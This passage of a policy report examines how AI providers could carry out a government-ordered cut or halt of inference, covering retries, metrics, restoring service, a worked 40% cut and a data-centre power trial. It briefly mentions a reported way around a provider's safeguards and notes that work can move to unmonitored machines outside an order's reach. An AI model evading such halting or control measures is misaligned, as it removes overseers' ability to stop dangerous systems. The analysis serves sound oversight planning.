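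The header isn't part of any web standard, so other clients may ignore it, and many applications have their own retry loops. HTTP has a standard status code, 451, for refusals on legal grounds. Using it would help developers distinguish a legal order from an ordinary overload, but their software would need code to handle it.

The gateway also needs enough capacity to refuse requests. In an example from Mendiratta and Fedorka, servers that answer 130 requests a second can refuse only 120 more before successful answers start to fall. Retries add to the load. A provider that normally handles 100 units of traffic and must refuse 60 will receive 100 if no client retries, but 220 if clients try each refused request three times in total.

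### Confirming the reduction

The kill-switch bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would have the Department of Homeland Security verify a cut through an audit, automatic operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, but it doesn't specify what the department should count.

Measuring the cut in requests would be misleading, because a provider could meet a target by refusing many small requests and leaving agents' large ones alone. Tokens are a better measure, though cached tokens take little computing. Chip time comes closest to the work done, but an engine processes requests from several classes in the same batch, so the provider would have to estimate each class's share.

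The government would also have to define normal traffic. If traffic averages 100 units over the day and drops to 50 at night, a ceiling of 40% of the average lets through 80% of the night's traffic. Basing the ceiling on traffic at the same hour in earlier weeks would avoid this.

An electricity meter gives inspectors a figure that doesn't depend on the provider's logs. But it can't distinguish inference from training. If the provider used the freed chips to train a new model, power use might barely change even though inference had been cut.

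### Restoring service

Restoring access to Anthropic's models took almost three weeks. According to Axios, federal agencies first judged the company's changes insufficient, then approved further fixes one by one. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but for the first week most subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly limits on it. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported way around its safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless.

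Perez points out that laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect restarting it. Of 40 legal and policy instruments in the survey, only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies when it may start again.

After a selective cut, the provider would also have to clear the postponed work. If it refused 25 units of bulk work an hour for three days, customers could return with 1,800 units. With capacity for 110 units an hour and normal traffic of 100, the provider would need 180 hours, or seven and a half days, to catch up, even if no postponed agent work came back. Expiry dates would reduce this backlog. Meta's queue already lets callers set one for each item, so that the system drops work nobody needs any more.

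The provider would have to raise the ceilings in steps and check after each one that essential requests were still succeeding. A controller like Cap-and-Track, which raises its rate by 3% every 15 seconds, could take agents from 10 units back to 45 in about 13 minutes if nothing interrupted the increases.

### A cut to 40% of normal

In the following hypothetical case, the government allows a provider 40% of its normal computing work.

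| Class | Normal | First plan |
|---|---|---|
| Essential chat | 5 | 5 |
| Other chat | 25 | 25 |
| Agents | 45 | 10 |
| Bulk | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

The plan meets the target exactly, but only if very little agent work is essential. If a quarter of agent work, or 11.25 points, serves essential users, the provider would miss the target by 1.25 points even if it recognised all of that work and refused all other agent work. It would then have to refuse some essential agent work, cut other chat to 23.75 points, or ask the government to allow 41.25 points.

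In practice the provider would also make mistakes about which agents are essential. If it admitted agents at random, only 2.5 of the 11.25 essential points would get through. The next table applies the three hypothetical classifiers from the earlier example. After serving essential chat, the provider has 35 points left to divide between agents and other chat.

| Classifier | Essential agent work served | Other agent work served | Left for other chat |
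|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (spares 80% of essential, 1% of others) | 9.0 | 0.3 | 25 |
| Medium (95% and 5%) | 10.7 | 1.7 | 22.6 |
| Lenient (99% and 20%) | 11.1 | 6.8 | 17.1 |

The strict classifier fits the original plan but refuses a fifth of the essential agent work. The lenient one accepts nearly all of that work but takes up almost a third of the capacity meant for other chat. That trade might be reasonable in a power shortage, but not if the government is worried about what agents are doing.

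Using smaller models would make the choice easier. If the provider moved half of other chat to a model that needs a quarter of the computing, all of that chat would take up about 15.6 points instead of 25. That would leave enough room even for the lenient classifier, provided that the order limits computing work and not the number of tokens or requests.

The provider might not be able to keep bulk work at zero either. If a tenth of that work is medical screening and similar jobs that can't be delayed for weeks, the provider would eventually have to take 2.5 points from elsewhere to run them.

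### Evidence that classes can be cut separately

Netflix's systems have kept user requests working while refusing most prefetch traffic, but they did this in response to overload, not to an order to cut to a set level. The closest published test with AI work is an electricity trial in Phoenix, Arizona. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes how software from Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 chips by 25% for three hours, as local utilities had specified.

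The experimenters gave each job one of four tags. One tag allowed no slowdown, and the others allowed the job to lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of its average speed. To reduce power, the software slowed chips, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips. It had 15 minutes to bring power down and 15 to bring it back. Afterwards, it had to keep power below the earlier level so that the returning work didn't cause a new peak. In a re-enactment of a Californian grid emergency, it cut power by 15% and then by a further 10% on demand. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, the software met every power target and no job lost more speed than its tag allowed.

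This trial is good evidence that a provider can cut tagged work to a set level and leave other work alone. But it was small, and the company that makes the software largely ran it. The experimenters chose the tags with industry partners, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate a job's importance. Much of the flexible work was training, which is easier to pause than an agent because, as *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) explains, a training job can resume from a saved state.

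The cut was also much smaller than 60%. In one of the four mixes of jobs, 14 of the 32 machines ran work that allowed no slowdown. Weighted by machine, the tags on the remaining work allowed a loss of only about 25% of the cluster's work, so a larger cut would have slowed some jobs more than their tags allowed.

### Work outside the order's reach

Providers already have some controls for stopping individual customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that four vendors offer parts of an off-switch, and that Anthropic's misuse policy escalates from throttling to suspension and then termination. These procedures respond to one customer's conduct and weren't designed to reduce a whole class of traffic. Perez also found that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a running model.

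Work that one provider refuses can run elsewhere. Suppose the providers under an order handle 70 of every 100 units of a country's inference and cut that to 28. If none of the 42 refused units move, the total falls to 58. If half of them move to providers or computers outside the order, the total is 79, so a 60% cut by the providers under the order reduces the total by only 21%.

Some of that outside work is very large. At Meta, six of the workloads that use Cap-and-Track used more than 4,000 chips at their peaks. A company can also download an open model and run it on a few machines in its own office, with no provider to receive an order. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers emergency shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI systems are confined to data centres, but these office machines are outside them.

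How much it matters that work moves elsewhere depends on the emergency. If one region is short of electricity, moving bulk work to another region achieves what the government wanted. But if the government wants to stop a dangerous kind of agent, moving it to an unmonitored computer could make things worse.

### Drills

There seems to be no published test of an AI provider cutting live inference to a mandated level, one request class at a time, though companies may have run such tests privately. Smaller tests are routine. For example, Red Hat advises llm-d operators to load their engines fully before going into production and check that important requests are still processed and the queues empty afterwards.

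The provider would also need to drill a selective cut while the engines had spare capacity, because a test at full load wouldn't show whether the ceilings held then. It could start in one region, with bulk customers who had agreed to take part and agents connected only to test systems. It would record how long each class took to reach its ceiling, how many essential requests failed, how much refused traffic came back as retries, and how many agents stopped with an action half done. Hospitals and emergency dispatchers would also have to take part, since only they could say which refused requests had mattered.
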